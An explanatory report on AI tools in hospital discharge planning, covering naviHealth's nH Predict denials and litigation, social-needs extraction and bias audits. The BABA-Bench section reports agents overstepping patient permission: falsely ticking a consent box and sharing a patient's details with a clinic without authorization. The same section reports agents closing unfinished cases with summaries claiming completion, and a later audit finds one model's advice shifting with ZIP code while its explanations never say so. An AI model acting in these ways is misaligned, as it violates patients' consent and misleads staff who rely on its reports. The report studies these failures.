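The inspector general found that insurers reversed at least 17% of all their denials, which is a much stronger basis for criticism than 18 cases. Of the naviHealth denials that were appealed, 97% were reversed. Healthcare Dive reported that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials and accounted for 42% of all the appeals. An insurer that reverses almost every denial that is appealed probably should have approved many of those requests at the start.

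But these figures cover refusals to admit patients, and UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict has any role in admissions. They strongly suggest a problem in naviHealth's admission decisions but are very weak evidence about the accuracy of its length-of-stay forecasts.

Reversal rates also vary widely by type of care. The companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. For inpatient rehabilitation, individual insurers' rates ranged from 14% to 86%. Patients probably don't differ that much between insurers, so some of the variation likely comes from how insurers handle requests and appeals.

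Appeals against the end of a stay, which first go to an independent review organization, may be much harder to win. Lokken, Perry and a third plaintiff, Carol Clemens, all lost such appeals. A fourth, Glennette Kell, won her first appeal, but UnitedHealthcare had sent her a new denial the day before the ruling, and she lost the next one. After a later operation, her doctor referred her to a nursing facility again, but she went home because she expected another refusal, a decision that denial statistics would not include. People who lose appeals are more likely to sue, so these cases don't show the typical success rate, but they are a reason not to assume that the 95% applies to appeals against the end of a stay.

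In a July 2026 letter, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare for the missing figures on the decisions that nH Predict is most likely to influence. They asked how many patients in skilled nursing facilities received notice that coverage was ending, how long those patients had been there, and how many appealed and won.

### Denials before and after naviHealth took over

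The 2024 Senate investigation drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It looked mainly at prior authorization, the insurer's approval before care begins. UnitedHealthcare's denials changed as follows:

| Share of requests that UnitedHealthcare denied | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
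| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare. The pandemic doesn't easily explain the rise, because Medicare relaxed some admission requirements between March 2020 and May 2023. That should have made denials less common, although private plans did not have to follow every change.

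The timing suggests that naviHealth's management contributed to the increase. It doesn't show how much was due to nH Predict, because naviHealth also brought its own staff, procedures and request forms. UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software during the same period. In early trials of one model, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed review, staff worked faster and denied more requests. The company said denials rose because reviewers had found evidence against approval that the original review had missed.

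The other two insurers also denied post-acute care disproportionately in 2022, at about three times the overall denial rate at CVS and more than 16 times at Humana. CVS had a different AI program for reducing spending on skilled nursing facilities, and its denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable. The investigators could not establish how much Humana used automation in its denials. High denial rates for post-acute care therefore don't depend on nH Predict, which is one of several ways to pursue the same savings.

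UnitedHealthcare also processed more than four times as many requests for home health care in naviHealth's first full year as in the year before. Some of these requests may have been for patients it had refused a place in a facility. UnitedHealthcare gave other reasons for the increase, including that it had started to require approval for home services that previously didn't need it. The data do not show how many of the home health patients had first asked for a facility.

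More recent figures suggest little improvement. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.9% of nursing-facility requests in June 2024, according to the senators' letter. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, in Becker's Payer Issues, reports that naviHealth denied 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73% of those for long-term acute care hospitals.

Across the 19 organizations, HHS OIG found that insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Reviewers may have assumed that residents already had enough help, but someone who gets help with washing and meals may also need daily therapy after a broken hip. HHS OIG recommended that Medicare's administrators find out why the denial rates differed.

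### Medicare's rule on individual circumstances

Medicare Advantage plans must cover the same basic care as traditional Medicare. Under federal rules in effect since January 2024, a plan may refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for care there. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* explains that the rules also prohibit plans from relying on an algorithm instead of the individual's circumstances when deciding whether care is medically necessary. A physician or another qualified clinician must review any denial on medical grounds.

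An insurer may still use a forecast under these rules. If nH Predict projects 17 days, a reviewer can check on Ruth around day 15, then use her condition and her therapists' notes to decide whether to end coverage. Ending coverage on day 17 because of the forecast would break the rule. Both decisions can produce the same letter with the same signature, so to tell them apart, a regulator would need to know what the reviewer read, how often reviewers depart from the forecast, and what happens to them when they do.

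A requirement for human review is therefore easy to satisfy on paper. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a pilot in six states in which traditional Medicare uses AI to help review requests for certain services, such as skin substitutes. Medicare's administrators emphasize that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that the denial rates are too high. In March 2026 it sued for records on the pilot's design and safeguards.

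The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended new rules to keep predictive software from unduly influencing reviewers. In their July 2026 letter, the senators asked UnitedHealthcare what policies it had introduced for this purpose since October 2025. A useful answer would have to cover the coordinators' performance targets, because a policy that guarantees a doctor's signature would leave those targets in place.

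### What the court has decided so far

On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed some of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in contracts. UnitedHealth promises in its plan documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The judge reasoned that a court could examine whether the company had kept its written promises without deciding what Medicare should cover.

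The court did not find that any of the allegations were true. Its ruling also means that the case depends less on the accuracy of nH Predict than publicity about a 90% error rate suggests. The plaintiffs could win even if the forecasts were accurate, provided they prove that the software made decisions the company had promised to leave to its staff, and they could lose if the forecasts were poor but clinicians made the decisions. A target that discouraged staff from departing from the forecast would be important evidence of whether staff made the decisions themselves.

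Since then the two sides have mostly fought over documents. In September 2025 the court refused UnitedHealth's request to deal with the named plaintiffs' claims first. When the plaintiffs asked about the company's "Responsible AI Board", UnitedHealth first said no such board existed, but later acknowledged that it had one called the "Artificial Intelligence Review Board".

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how naviHealth built nH Predict, whether it designed the tool to replace doctors, who sat on the review board, and what savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the case moved towards class certification over the summer, when a court decides whether the plaintiffs can represent other members. The newsletter describes the recent filings as mostly routine scheduling orders and a new answer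 from UnitedHealth. Humana was still defending its own case. No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced the judgement of UnitedHealth's staff.

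## Software for hospital social workers: finding needs and drafting plans

Some software has a more modest purpose than nH Predict and helps social workers identify which patients need them, what is keeping a patient in hospital, and what a plan could include. The social worker still makes the assessment, so software mistakes should do less harm, as long as someone notices them.

### Social needs in the notes

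Hospitals record diagnoses as standard codes, mainly for billing. The code sets include entries for homelessness, unemployment and having no family caregiver, but staff rarely use these. *Social Determinants of Health Prediction for ICD-9 Code with Reasoning Models* (Khan, Landes and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which physicians entered such codes as little as 2% of the time, even in groups with documented social needs. Social needs are more often recorded in free text, which a social worker can read but a search of the coded fields will miss.

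Khan and colleagues tested whether language models could supply the missing codes. They used notes from 139 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Before the test, they added codes that the physicians had left out. For example, one homeless patient was unemployed according to the notes, but the record had only the code for homelessness. The best of seven models, GPT-5-mini, got every code right for 72% of the admissions and reached an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, and it reaches 1 only if a model finds every case with no false positives.

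The results for four of the eight codes show how much depends on the fact in question:

| Code | Admissions with the code | Share the model found | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homelessness | 97 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Unemployment | 28 | 84.5% | 95.9% |
| Inadequate material resources | 8 | 70.8% | 100% |
| No family caregiver | 12 | 52.8% | 95.8% |

Homelessness makes up nearly half of the codes in the sample (97 of 207), and clinicians tend to describe it in the same few words, so it raises the overall score a good deal. The most useful code for discharge planning is probably "no family caregiver", but the model missed about half of those cases.

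The researchers' instructions may be partly responsible. They told the model to use that code only if the notes showed no family contact, no support and nobody to help, and not for someone who merely lives alone, so it would not flag Ruth. These rules are sensible for billing, but a social worker deciding whom to visit would want to see the doubtful cases too.

Social factors are easier to extract from notes when a clinician has already written a social history. Dogan, Yu and Peng (2026), in *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes*, gave models only that section, which averages about 37 words, and had them pick out living status, employment, and use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs. OpenAI's o4-mini reached an F1 of 0.87 overall, 0.88 for living status and 0.84 for employment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.91 for living status. Both are 2025 models, so newer ones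 may well do better.

One worked example in the paper by Dogan and colleagues labels a widow as living "with others", although she lives alone and her daughter lives five minutes away. That is probably a slip, but a case manager who saw only the label would think somebody was in the house at night.

Hospitals are starting to build software into their record systems that extracts patients' social needs from notes. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, describes a tool that uses GPT-4.1 to summarize these needs from clinical notes and nurses' screening answers. The tool produces the summary when the patient leaves, which could help the clinic that sees the patient next but is too late to help choose the discharge destination.

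There is little research on what to do with the extracted facts. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Inform Care Coordination*, Davis, Pinto and Patel (2025) searched for studies published up to November 2023 that used AI to find or address unmet social needs in care coordination, and found eight. One classified social workers' notes by the work they recorded, such as financial planning, counselling or arranging transport. This could show a manager how the department spends its time, but it would not identify patients whom no social worker had met.

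### Indiana's predictions of who needs a social worker

A model can also use the rest of a patient's record to predict needs that nobody has written down. In *Precision Health–Enabled Machine Learning to Identify Need for Wraparound Social Services*, Kasthurirathne, Grannis and colleagues (2020) did this for Eskenazi Health, a public health system in Indianapolis with many low-income patients. They used data on 72,484 adults who had at least one outpatient visit between October 2016 and May 2018. The results may not apply to someone like Ruth, because the study covered primary care rather than inpatient discharge and the patients' average age was 44.

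The researchers built separate models for referrals to behavioural health services, dietitians, social workers and other services such as financial planning. The patient data covered age, insurance, earlier visits, illnesses, medicines and 12 social risk factors drawn from diagnosis codes. The researchers added 60 neighbourhood measures from sources such as the census and community health surveys. The algorithm adds small decision trees one at a time, much as SURGE-Ahead's algorithm adds rules. They trained the models on 80% of the patients and tested them on the other 20%.

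With patient data alone, the social-work model identified 72.4% of the patients who had a referral, and 95.8% of its flags were correct. Its AUC was 0.94. Adding neighbourhood data made no significant difference to any of the four models. Kasthurirathne and colleagues suggest that their patients lived in fairly similar conditions, so neighbourhood did little to distinguish those who needed help from those who didn't. A hospital with both rich and poor patients might benefit more from neighbourhood data.

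The 95.8% is probably higher than clinic staff would see. Only 5.7% of the patients in the full sample had a social-work referral. At that rate, about 86% of flags would be correct, given the reported sensitivity and the specificity of 99.3% (the share of patients without a referral whom the model left unflagged). The test group may therefore have had a larger share of referred patients than the clinics did.

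The training label is a bigger problem because, like a past discharge destination, it records what staff did rather than what the patient needed. If a man skips meals to pay for his medicines but never mentions it, nobody refers him, and if the software flags him, that counts as an error in testing.

Predicting what patients report seems to be harder. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026) reviews 17 US studies, including one of a Kaiser Permanente model that used health records to predict self-reported food insecurity, financial distress or housing instability, with an AUC of 0.68. Predicting self-reported needs probably explains some of the gap between 0.68 and Indiana's 0.94, but not all of it, because the patients and the needs also differed.

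Only one of Razzano's 17 studies evaluated an intervention, a financial assistance programme for cancer outpatients. The Indiana group has gone further than most towards practical use. When it shared scores from an earlier version of its models with primary-care staff, referrals increased, although that doesn't necessarily mean patients got what they needed. *Effectiveness of a clinical decision support system with prediction modeling* (Mazurenko, Harle and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test predictions of social need in the emergency department, but no results appear to be public yet.

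### Why a patient is still in hospital

Once a patient is medically ready, a general prediction of need is less useful than knowing what is holding up the discharge. The Gold Coast Hospital and Health Service in Queensland, Australia, has a team that identifies barriers to discharge and works with outside organizations such as aged-care facilities and legal bodies. Butler and Tomaszczyk's *Classifying inpatient barriers to discharge using language models* describes software that sorts the barriers in a patient's notes into six major classes and 113 subclasses. A patient can have several barriers at once, and the software updates the list when staff add new notes.

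| | 6 classes | 113 subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with every label right | 43% | 5% |
| F1 score | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Hamming accuracy (share of all yes-or-no labels that are right) | not reported | 97% |

To see what these figures mean, suppose that three subclasses apply to Ruth: no help at night, stairs she can't climb and unpaid rent. (The names are invented.) The software correctly flags the stairs, but it also flags a wait for a nursing-home place, which doesn't apply to her.

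Her F1 score is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of real barriers. That is 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.40, close to the published 0.43. The software did not get every label right, so she is among the 95% of patients for whom it fails the strictest test. Her Hamming accuracy is 97%, because 110 of the 113 labels are correct. Software that flagged nothing would also get 110 right, so the 97% has the same weakness as the accuracy of a tool that always predicts "home".

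Scoring is more lenient with the six broad classes. If the stairs, the rent and the nursing-home place all belong to a class called "accommodation", the wrong flag still falls into a correct class. Ruth then has two real classes, accommodation and care at home, and the software has found one of them, for an F1 of 0.67. But a social worker needs the detail, because problems with a landlord and with stairs require calls to different people.

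Butler and Tomaszczyk call the 5% "pitiful" and say that people must check the tool's output. They report that the tool greatly reduces the time spent classifying barriers by hand, but they give no times. This is plausible, since correcting a list is usually faster than writing one. But a checker who looks only at the flagged barriers will delete the nursing-home place and never learn about the nights.

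The hospital service also hopes to train a better model on the labels it collects. Staff will have to add the barriers the software missed as well as remove its mistakes, or the next version will learn the same omissions.

### From referral to draft plan

*MedSWFlow*, from a team in Shanghai, describes software that attempts the next step and drafts a case plan. The user enters the patient's medical background, family situation, psychosocial problems, resources and reason for referral, or pastes in a narrative that the software sorts under the same headings. The software then lists missing or unclear information and sends the case to a language model of the user's choice, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, in six steps:

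1. Assessment: organize the known facts about the patient's functioning and surroundings.
2. Problem analysis: choose one or two priority problems and look for what causes them.
3. Goals: set short-, medium- and longer-term goals that staff can check.
4. Intervention planning: specify who will do what, for whom and when.
5. Risk anticipation: identify what could go wrong, such as too heavy a burden on the family.
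6. Evaluation: decide how staff will judge whether the plan was carried out and helped.

The first three steps draft an assessment form and the last three draft a service plan, both for a social worker to revise.

The instructions usefully tell the model to mark missing facts as unknown. SURGE-Ahead's dashboard would fill a gap with a typical value, but a MedSWFlow draft for Ruth should list Anna's availability as something to find out. The developers concede that a model may not always follow this instruction, and they do not report how often it does.

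The fixed order makes it easier to trace where a statement came from, but it can carry an early mistake into later steps. If the first step wrongly labels Anna "the main caregiver", the later steps may assign her the evening medicines, the shopping and the follow-up visits. A reviewer who corrects only the final plan could leave the wrong description in the assessment form for the next reader to find.

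No published evidence yet shows that the drafts improve care. The developers present three illustrative cases and state that these are not evidence of effectiveness. In a companion study, expert social workers assessed plans from the same workflow, but the results don't appear to be public. Even favourable ratings would not show whether the drafts save time once checking is included, or whether patients do better.

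### The daughter in Shanghai

One of the three cases concerns a 92-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease who recovered slowly from surgery. She had lost much of her ability to function and resisted some care. Her discharge was more than four weeks late. Her husband and two sons lived abroad and mainly helped with money. A daughter in Shanghai dealt with the hospital but would not take full responsibility for her care, because of old family tensions and the burden involved.

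Nobody had agreed to provide the daily care, but a simple record listing a spouse, three children, money and a relative in the same city could make this family look well supported.

MedSWFlow's draft plan had two main parts. The first was a structured discussion with the patient about where she wanted to live, what mattered most in her care and how much help she would accept. In the second, the patient, her daughter, the social worker and a possible care institution would meet to settle the limits of the daughter's role, who would pay, who would monitor the care and the institution's conditions for admitting the patient.

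This is a sensible agenda, and more useful than advice to "improve family communication". But most of the work is still to come:

| | What the draft supplied | What the social worker must verify | What the social worker must negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's wishes | Topics for a discussion | Whether she can make this decision | Which care she will accept |
| The daughter's role | A meeting about its limits | What she does now and can keep doing | Which tasks, if any, she will take on |
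| Money | Financial responsibilities as an agenda item | The cost, and how much the family abroad can pay | Who pays, and for how long |
| A place to go | A meeting with a possible institution | Whether it has a bed and she is eligible | The conditions for taking her |

The developers list bed availability, eligibility, costs, decision-making capacity, family consent and local discharge rules as things to check. The other entries follow from the facts of the case.

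The proposed meeting is supposed to settle financial responsibilities, but the developers do not list the husband and sons, who provide the money, as participants. A social worker would probably notice this at once and arrange a call. Without one, the daughter might have to speak for relatives she may be in conflict with.

"Will not take on full care" is also compatible with many arrangements. The daughter might visit on Sundays, or handle paperwork but not washing. She might agree to more in front of her mother than she would in private, so the social worker may want to speak to her alone first. The choice and order of questions could matter as much as the plan.

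Drafting the plan faster is unlikely to shorten a four-week delay by much. It might save a social worker an hour of writing, which is useful, but the patient is more likely to be waiting for the family to agree or for a bed.

### Asking patients directly

When medical records lack information about social needs, hospitals can ask every patient a standard set of questions. The NEEDS trial at the University of Utah tested this in discharge planning. *Social Needs and Resources in the Evaluation and Enhancement of Discharge Support* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva) lists the trial (NCT04248738) as completed, and *Impact of Social Risk Screening on Discharge Care Processes and Postdischarge Outcomes* (Wallace, Bristol and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

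Nurse case managers were to ask 14 questions on admission. Ten were about needs such as food, housing and transport, and four were about whether someone could help with practical tasks such as errands, medicines and meals. The case manager then judged whether the patient would have adequate resources after discharge. If the answer was "no" or "not likely", a banner appeared in the record and the research team messaged the physician.

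The study compared 2,383 discharges before the change with 1,747 afterwards. It found no significant difference in how ready patients felt to leave, how well they coped at home, or how often they returned to hospital or the emergency department.

After adjustment, the odds of readmission were only 9% lower in the second period than in the first, with a plausible range from 44% lower to 46% higher. The unadjusted readmission rate fell from 27% to 17%, but the patients had changed. In the first period 45% came from surgical units, compared with 76% in the second, and more of the later admissions were planned.

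The trial was a weak test of screening because case managers screened only 26% of the patients in the second period. If screening had cut readmissions among those patients from 20% to 15%, the rate for the whole group would have fallen by only 1.3 percentage points, far too little for a study of this size to detect. The researchers also did not track what staff did about the needs they found.

Before the change, the odds that staff recorded contact with the family had been rising by 18% a month. Afterwards, they fell by about 4% a month. Wallace and colleagues think that pandemic restrictions on contact and pressure to discharge patients quickly may explain much of this. The intervention was meant to start conversations about home, but families often couldn't come in while it was running.

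Wallace and colleagues interviewed 15 physicians, who mostly preferred to learn about patients' circumstances from team meetings and conversations. One felt very limited in what they could do for people without housing, insurance or food. Another thought that a patient with a well-dressed relative and double private insurance probably didn't need to be asked about their circumstances. Physicians who assume this could easily overlook a family that is running out of money.

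Even when staff ask about social needs, they may not get a full answer. *Hospitalized patients' health‐related social needs* (O'Leary, Pollack and colleagues, 2025) compared two interviews with each of 413 patients at a Chicago hospital. Nurses asked about six needs during the admission assessment, and researchers asked the same questions on the second or third day.

| Need | Found by hospital staff | Found by researchers |
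|---|---|---|
| Affording medicines | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| Housing | 6.8% | 12.6% |
| Food | 9.0% | 16.5% |
| Transport | 8.2% | 15.7% |

The wording probably wasn't the main problem, because the researchers got similar answers on housing, food and transport when they used a different questionnaire. O'Leary and colleagues suggest that nurses were busy with urgent treatment, and that patients may have felt too ill to talk about rent or feared that staff would judge them. By the second or third day, patients were probably more settled, and they may also have found it easier to tell a researcher than their own nurse.

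Another 628 patients completed the researchers' interview but had no hospital screening to compare it with. None of the hospital's six questions covered who would help at home, so Ruth could answer them all truthfully without mentioning Anna.

No trial seems to have compared predicting patients' social needs with asking about them on the same wards, and the two probably work better together. Prediction takes little staff time and can cover everyone with a record, so a hospital that cannot interview every patient properly could use it to decide whom a social worker visits first. But a low score should not be a reason to skip the conversation with Ruth and Anna, because the model may miss people whose needs nobody recorded.

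### Finding the right service

Identifying a need helps only if someone can then find a service that will take the patient. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents, which are language models that can take actions, could find such services by talking to a user and searching a database. The database contained 3,971 real services from Indiana's 211 directory, part of a US network that refers people to local help. Another language model played the person seeking help.

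Seven models each handled the same 240 conversations. The agent had up to eight turns to learn what the user needed, where they lived, when they were free, which documents they had and how they could apply. It then had to search the directory and recommend a service. Some users needed two services.

Qwen3.7-Max did best at recommending services, getting them exactly right in 67.5% of conversations. The models did worse at entering all the user's requirements correctly in the search, which even the best at this task, GPT-5.4, did in only 38.75% of conversations. An agent can therefore reach the right service partly by luck, because the requirement it left out happened not to matter. The same omission could send another patient to an office that is closed on the only day they can go.

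The agents had most trouble in two situations:

| Share of conversations with the right services | Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A service matches the user's first request | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| No service matches until the user accepts an alternative | 52.5% | 55.8% |
| The user answers clearly | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| The user contradicts themselves | 41.7% | 18.8% |

When a search returned no results, the agent was supposed to ask which requirement the user could relax, change that one and keep the rest. Many agents gave up, widened the search too far or lost details they had already collected. The contradictions were obvious, such as a user who was both free and not free on Thursday morning. The simulated user would give the true answer if asked to clarify, so one more question could have resolved the contradiction.

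Real families are often less clear than that. Anna's "I'll see what I can do" needs the same kind of follow-up as a contradiction would. A social worker would ask what she could do on Monday night.

The benchmark is easier than real life in some ways. Each need has exactly one correct service, the directory entries don't go out of date during the test, and a recommendation counts as a success without anyone calling the service to check for a waiting list.

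### Securing a service with the patient's permission

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests agents on the work that comes after the recommendation. It turns 47 real patient-advocacy cases into simulations in which an agent must deal with insurers, clinics, suppliers and others. In one, a patient covered by both Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, needs a new walker. The agent has to find out which programme pays, get a prescription and place the order.

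Expert advocates specified the required outcomes and the unsafe actions for each case. The researchers then scored every attempt in two ways. The outcome score counts attempts that secured everything the patient needed. A "strict pass" also requires that the agent had permission for each protected step, relied only on confirmed facts and did nothing prohibited.

| | Secured everything needed | Strict pass |
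|---|---|---|
| All 14 models | 46.7% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% |

Of the 1,974 attempts, some achieved the full outcome, and agents broke at least one rule in 28% of these. Claude Opus 5, the model with the best outcomes, broke a rule in 36% of its successful attempts, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A hospital that considered only outcomes could therefore choose an agent that oversteps its permission more often. With only 47 cases, the top models' strict-pass rates were too close to rank.

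Most permission failures concerned the patient's consent, and the largest group involved sharing information without it. In one case, a man who wanted a mobility scooter through Ohio's Medicaid programme allowed Claude Opus 5 to contact his primary care office. The agent then ticked a box on the consent form stating that he had reviewed when the permission would end and how to revoke it, though it had never asked him about either. Later, without his authorization, it booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number. Across the models, 16 attempts at this case got everything required, and all of them included a false statement of this kind on the consent form.

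The agents opened an optional short guide to consent in 76% of attempts, but it helped only modestly. Comparing attempts by the same model, permission failures occurred in 29% of those in which it opened the guide and 39% of the others. Attempts that broke rules tended to be longer, so the agents were not usually taking shortcuts.

The agents also gave up early: 71% of the attempts that fell short of the full outcome ended because the agent closed the case with work still open. Of the closing summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 32% came from attempts that had not achieved everything required. For a patient about to go home, a record that wrongly lists a walker as ordered could be worse than an open task, because nobody will follow up.

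The agents did far better when they didn't have to work out the steps themselves. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified sequence of steps for each case, strict-pass rates rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. This suggests that a social worker who knows the local services could set out the steps and software could carry out the routine ones, within the permission the patient has given. But the sequences in the test were already known to work, whereas in the Shanghai case nobody could write one until the daughter had decided what she was willing to do.

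All three researchers list the company Baba among their affiliations, and the cases came from a single care-advocacy platform. The researchers did not score human advocates by the same rules, so it's hard to know how far the best agents fall short of an experienced advocate. People surely stretch consent too, for instance by booking a clinic after a patient has said "please just sort it out".

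## When income, housing or address changes the advice

Once software has found in the notes that Ruth lives alone and is behind on her rent, both facts can change the advice she gets. Living alone is a good reason to add support, such as a morning aide, because nobody else is there to help. Owing rent is a good reason to ask about financial help, but not to offer her less rehabilitation than a homeowner who is equally weak.

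Ruth may not go to a facility if she can't pay her share of the cost. The tool should still advise that she needs rehabilitation and list cost as an obstacle, so that a social worker can look for funding. If it simply recommends home, staff won't see that she needed rehabilitation.

### Changing one detail at a time

A paired-patient test shows whether a social detail changes a tool's advice. The tester writes two versions of a case with the same medical facts, changes one social detail, and compares the answers. For Ruth, the basic version would give her age, pneumonia, walking frame and trouble bathing. The tester could then add one detail at a time:

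| Detail added | Reasonable change in the advice | Change that would need a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | More help at home, or a question about who could stay | Less therapy |
| Behind on her rent | A referral for financial help | Less rehabilitation |
| Address in a poor area | None | Any |
| Has donated to the hospital | None | Any |

One pair of cases proves little, so the tester needs many. Suppose the tester runs 100 invented cases through a tool twice, once with "has a comfortable pension" and once with "is behind on the rent".

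| | Behind on rent: rehabilitation | Behind on rent: no rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable pension: rehabilitation | 30 | 10 |
| Comfortable pension: no rehabilitation | 4 | 56 |

The tool recommends rehabilitation for 40 patients when they are described as having a pension, and for 34 when the same patients are described as having unpaid rent. Switching from the pension to the unpaid rent changes the advice for 14 patients, with ten losing the recommendation and four gaining it. Comparing only the totals, which differ by six, would miss more than half of these changes.

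Some of the 14 may be noise, because many language models give different answers when asked the same question again. The tester should also run the same version of each case twice. If seven answers change between these identical runs, a count of 14 is much less alarming, though a ten-to-four split would still justify a larger test.

### The postal code in Chicago

A social detail can do harm even when it makes a model more accurate. Nordling's *A fairer way forward for AI in health care* describes a model that data scientists at the University of Chicago's hospitals began training at the end of 2017, using three years of records to predict how long patients would stay. They wanted to assign case managers to the patients likely to leave earliest, to remove anything that might delay their discharge.

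Marshall Chin, a physician and ethicist at the University of Chicago, explains in UChicago News' *How algorithms can create inequality in health care* that the team started with clinical data and found that adding patients' postal codes improved predictions of length of stay. Patients from poor or predominantly African American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so using the model would have directed case managers mainly to white, better-off patients, who probably needed them least.

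Suppose two women have the same illness, and the clinical data predict a four-day stay for each. Past patients from the first woman's wealthy neighbourhood left half a day earlier than their clinical data predicted, while those from the second woman's poor neighbourhood left half a day later. Adding postal codes changes the women's predicted stays to 3.5 and 4.5 days. If the hospital assigns case managers to patients with predicted stays of four days or less, both women qualify on clinical data alone, but adding postal codes disqualifies the second. If patients from her neighbourhood stayed longer because nobody had arranged their home care, she loses the case manager who would have arranged hers.

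The better predictions were probably correct, but it was a mistake to assume that the patients who will leave soonest gain most from a case manager. A hospital could instead have used the same predictions to send case managers to patients whose expected stay was longer than their illness explained. Using the postal code would then have directed help towards poorer neighbourhoods.

Nordling reports that the team could not explain the longer stays. The patients may have arrived sicker, and a case manager could do little about that. But adding the postal code improved a model that already had clinical data, so differences in recorded illness probably don't fully explain the longer stays.

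The pattern extends beyond Chicago. *Healthcare utilization following hip fractures based on social vulnerability status*, which covers US patients from 2016 to 2020, found that patients in the lowest income quarter had 37% higher odds than those in the highest of staying five days or more. They also had 19% higher odds of going home, and a model trained on past destinations would reproduce that difference.

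Chin says the Chicago team was horrified and took the problem to the hospital's Diversity and Equity Committee. The team and the committee designed a checklist for building and using models, according to *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018), which Chin wrote with researchers from Google.

### Scans, tests and mental-health referrals

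The Chicago team could see which input caused the problem. A language model processes whole notes and was trained on a vast amount of other text, so comparing paired patients is often the only practical way to find the cause.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, ran one of the largest such tests. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and were more likely to recommend no further testing for low-income patients. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental-health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, and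 that all nine models showed these patterns.

These results show that income changed the advice, but not which advice was right. The models may have recommended too few scans for poor patients, too many for rich ones, or both.

In a smaller audit, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 100 invented cases from stomach and bowel clinics. Compared with patients given no social description, the odds of a recommended mental-health assessment were 49% higher for low-income patients, 48% higher for unemployed patients and 63% higher for Black patients without housing. These assessments are nominally extra care, but they could also mean that a poor patient's stomach pain is more likely to be put down to anxiety.

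### Five digits and an emergency visit

Both of those audits stated the patient's social position outright. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, also tested whether a model would infer it from a US ZIP code. In every version, the patient had blurred vision, morning nausea and a headache that had been constant for two weeks. These symptoms can mean raised pressure inside the skull and need urgent attention whoever has them.

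Wong used six pairs of ZIP codes, each with one richer and one poorer area. In the New York pair, median household income was $158,677 on the Upper East Side and $24,086 in the South Bronx. Other versions had no ZIP code but described the patient's insurance, job or housing.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra emergency referrals for poorer ZIP codes | 11.4 points | −0.1 points | 2.0 points |
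| Pairs in which the poorer ZIP code had more | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Range of referral rates when status was stated | 23–73% | 63–100% | 87–100% |

Only Gemini's advice changed reliably with the ZIP code. It sent 75.1% of patients from poorer areas to the emergency department, compared with 63.7% of those from richer ones. Stated status strongly affected both Gemini's and Claude's advice. Claude, for example, sent every uninsured patient to the emergency department, compared with 63% of those with private insurance through a finance job. The evidence that status affected GPT's advice is weak, although Wong counts it as an effect. GPT's lowest rate was for an uninsured patient with two jobs, and its highest was for a patient described only as uninsured.

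None of this appeared in Gemini's explanations. Wong searched 2,100 of its answers to versions with a ZIP code, and none mentioned income, cost, location or the ZIP code itself. When the versions stated the patient's status, Gemini rated the danger at about 8 out of 10 every time, although its referral rate ranged from 23% to 73%. A nurse who read one answer would find a sensible list of warning signs and no reason to object, because the pattern is visible only across many answers.

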